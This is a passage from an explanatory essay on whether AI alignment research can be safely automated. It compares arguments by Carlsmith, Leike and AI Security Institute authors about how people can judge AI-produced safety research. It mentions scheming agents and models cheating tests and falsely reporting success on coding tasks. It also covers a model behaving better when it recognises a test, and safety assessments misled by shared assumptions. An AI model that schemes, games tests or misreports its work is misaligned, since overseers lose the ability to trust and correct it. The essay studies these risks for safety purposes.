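| "Number go up" | They see whether a measure improves | Making a model flatter its users less often |
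| "Normal science" | They interpret experiments and test further predictions | Working out which internal processes produce a model's answers |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a new system is safe |

Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers was "number go up" research. Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is normal science, which people have evaluated fairly well in fields such as physics and biology. They have been much worse at evaluating work in philosophy, futurism and political debate, because experts often remain as divided after thinking and arguing as they were before. An idea can also move between categories. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research in his sense because it made predictions that astronomers could test.

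Normal science has a good record across whole fields over decades, but individual papers can still be unreliable. Only about half of the papers that SCORE tested replicated, although all of them had passed peer review. Carlsmith's comparison is therefore encouraging about research that people have time to repeat and build on, but much less so about research that someone has to approve after a few hours of reading.

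### Judging the work or judging its source

Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To find out whether a textbook on string theory is accurate, a reader could learn string theory and check the book, or look into who wrote it and how it was reviewed. Most people do some of both. The less able they are to check the contents, the more they have to rely on what they know about the source.

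Colleagues usually have good reason to believe that a human researcher was trying to get the right answer. They may have less reason to believe this of an AI system, so they have to evaluate its work more thoroughly or learn more about the system. They could study how it behaves on tasks where they can check its answers, or examine its internal processes for signs of deception. Either way, they need to know whether it will be as honest and careful on research they can't check as on research they can.

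AI can also help people evaluate the work. Methods for this, known as scalable oversight, include breaking a hard question into easier parts and having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Leike cites an experiment in which an AI model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. But Carlsmith warns that a large team of untrained people probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, even if someone split it into small questions and AI systems debated each one.

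### Why Carlsmith is hopeful

Carlsmith is hopeful partly because he only aims for AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and people already evaluate work at that level. He does not assume that people could evaluate the work of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in other fields, such as medical research, and the solutions may carry over to alignment.

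His main proposal is to automate the testable research first. AI systems could then run huge numbers of experiments on methods of oversight and on how AI systems work internally, and people could use the results to evaluate conceptual research. In a talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he adds that researchers can experiment on AI models faster and more freely than biologists can on living things, and that they can read and change every part of a model.

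This plan avoids one circularity, because people would start with research they can already evaluate. However, it still depends on the experiments being informative about conceptual work. An oversight method that helps people find errors in code may not help them judge a safety argument, and nobody has an answer key for safety arguments.

Carlsmith acknowledges other limits. Companies might solve the evaluation problem in medicine only after they have built dangerous AI. A failure in alignment could also do much more harm than a failure in research on making AI more capable, after which a company can usually start again.

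A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that companies can ultimately judge their progress in making AI more capable by objective measures such as revenue, while progress in alignment has to be assessed by human judgment that may be faulty. The commenter concludes that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment. Safety research would then fall behind even if Carlsmith's plan worked.

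### The AI Security Institute's argument

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case against relying on human evaluation. Its four authors, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, imagine a series of increasingly capable AI agents. Each agent helps people study the next one and estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

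Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the case in which everyone works in good faith and the safety assessment looks convincing but is wrong. They assume that the first agent is honest, and they set aside the case in which people and AI fail to find a solution and know they have failed.

Their argument starts from the difference between "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks, which they take from Leike's later writing. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task may still be easy to judge without such criteria. Most people, for example, can tell whether a photo contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgment of them is also systematically flawed, because more opinions won't fix an error that most people make.

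They think a safety assessment can't avoid such tasks. Developers can't safely release a powerful agent just to see whether it causes a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to decide how much this evidence reveals about the agent's behaviour after release, and combine many uncertain results into one estimate. If people's judgments are flawed and developers use them to train AI agents, the agents will learn the same flaws.

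### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human research contains these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why people may find it harder to spot them in research by AI:

- Training rewards AI agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people miss.
- Agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would, and reviewers may not think to look for them.
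- Agents that share a model and training data will probably make many of the same mistakes.
- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers rush and overlook connections between studies.
- The solution for a superintelligence may rely on arguments that no person can follow.

The first reason is Wentworth's objection again. As an example of the second, they imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested, which might then behave better than usual.

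The reasons are plausible, but the paper doesn't compare how many errors people miss in human and AI research. Its evidence about current models comes from errors that people caught. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Researchers could recognise these failures because they knew in advance that no honest solution existed. The figures show that AI agents sometimes misreport their work, but they don't show that a reviewer would fail to notice.

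Some unfamiliar mistakes are no harder to find than familiar ones. For example, a reviewer who looks at the file names would probably spot "scheming_test.py" at once. AI reviewers may also notice mistakes that people miss, though this helps less if they run on the same model as the agent whose work they review.

### Ten papers with one false assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, so if the theory is wrong, they may all be misleading.

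Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that the agent is as likely to be scheming as not, and that each paper describes one test. The test relies on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If the assumption is true, an honest agent passes 90% of the time and a scheming agent 30%. If it is false, the test can't tell them apart, and both pass 90% of the time. A scheming agent then passes a single test with probability

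0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36

If each paper relies on a different assumption, the tests are independent. An honest agent is then about 9,500 times as likely as a scheming one to pass all ten, since (0.9 / 0.36)¹⁰ ≈ 9,500.

If all ten papers rely on the same assumption, a scheming agent passes all the tests with probability

0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

An honest agent passes them all with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is only ten times as likely. The chance that the agent is scheming is therefore one in 11:

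| Papers in which the agent passed | Chance of scheming, separate assumptions | Chance of scheming, one shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9% |
| 100 | Practically 0% | 9% |

Someone who mistook the shared assumption for ten separate ones would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly 900. More papers of the same kind don't help. Testing the assumption itself would be much more useful. If further research lowered the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming after ten passed tests would fall to about 1%.

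A reviewer who reads the papers one at a time could judge each correctly and still miss the problem. The shared assumption in this example is easy to identify once someone looks for it, but Bowkis and colleagues expect others to be hidden in the agents' training or in the habits of a whole research community. The connections between studies can also change. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at the same time.

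One response is to base the assessment on a few key papers, but if an AI agent selects them, people have to trust its selection. Another is to draw a network showing which assumptions and results depend on which others, as engineers have proposed for safety cases in other fields. The network makes known connections explicit, but can't include those that nobody has noticed.

### Whether safety research gets a second try

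Bowkis and colleagues use the history of science to show that expert judgment is often wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the aether's expected effect on the speed of light and did not find it. Einstein's special theory of relativity made the aether unnecessary in 1905.

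The paper goes too far when it says that the aether lacked supporting evidence. Light behaves like a wave, and all the other waves that physicists understood well needed a medium, so believing in the aether was reasonable, though wrong. The example still supports the paper's main point that physics progressed because experiments corrected its mistakes, not because physicists avoided making them. Bowkis and colleagues add that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

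A developer who wrongly concludes that an AI agent is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake, and might not get a chance to correct it. Physicists, by contrast, could be wrong about the aether for decades without endangering anyone. Correction can be slow even when specialists see the error quickly, as it was with the arsenic-life paper.

Researchers could recover from some mistakes in alignment research, though. They can provoke bad behaviour in weaker models, try to fix it and learn from their failures. In reward hacking, for example, a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Christiano has argued that researchers can almost certainly study this behaviour before it becomes dangerous. He thinks there is a better than even chance that they could study deceptive models in the same way, if such models turn out to be a problem.

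Carlsmith also points out that engineers often use what they know to judge cases they haven't yet observed, as they do with rockets and nuclear reactors. That requires a detailed understanding of the system, which researchers don't yet have for AI models.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can test methods on current models, whose written reasoning often reveals their intentions. They doubt that the same methods will work on models that outperform people at the relevant tasks. Repeated testing can therefore correct mistakes that show up in weaker systems, but not one that first appears in a system capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

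### Where the two sides differ

The two sides agree on a lot. Leike wrote that if people optimise any measure of good alignment research for too long, they will get research that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed, though he thinks such measures can still be useful for a while. Bowkis and colleagues are less willing to rely on them, because people may not notice when the measures stop working.

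They also differ on how much of the work people can test. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that researchers can build an AI system that matches the best human alignment researchers without first making a major conceptual advance that they can't test. He accepts that someone would still have to combine the evidence to judge whether the system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues see that judgment as the central difficulty, one that recurs with every new agent.

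Another question is whether people should ever trust AI systems on work they can't check. Leike wanted to avoid this as far as possible, and compared relying on generalisation without evaluating the results to "flying blind". Carlsmith would rely more on evidence about the system as its work becomes harder to evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues see generalisation and scalable oversight as the two leading options, and consider both unproven. Existing oversight methods can split a safety assessment into smaller questions, but have no good way to combine answers that share assumptions.

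### Tests that could narrow the disagreement

Researchers can study some of these questions now, using hard problems whose answers are already known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the notes, code and early results of research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends. The agents would continue the work, and researchers could compare the agents' conclusions with the original teams' findings. They could also ask people who don't know those findings to review the agents' work, to see how often a convincing report turns out to be wrong.

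This would be close to the real task, but the sample would probably be too easy, because it would contain only projects that people managed to settle. The judgments that worry Bowkis and colleagues may have no clear outcome before deployment. The original team could also have been wrong.

Another proposal uses tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for non-experts. Non-experts would evaluate AI work with various kinds of help, and experts would mark their answers. If AI help brings non-experts close to the experts' accuracy, the result would support Leike and Carlsmith. If it mainly makes them more confident, Bowkis and colleagues would have a stronger case. The non-experts stand in for people overseeing an AI system that knows more than they do, although a future system's advantage over human experts may be much larger than the experts' advantage over non-experts.

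Researchers could also test how well AI agents combine evidence by asking them to predict events that depend on one another. An agent that treats ten related events as independent will make overconfident forecasts.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose a contest in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI help. As in the *BMJ* trials, the organisers would know which errors the reviewers should find. A team can only hide errors it has thought of, though, so the contest may leave out mistakes that neither people nor AI agents know they are making.
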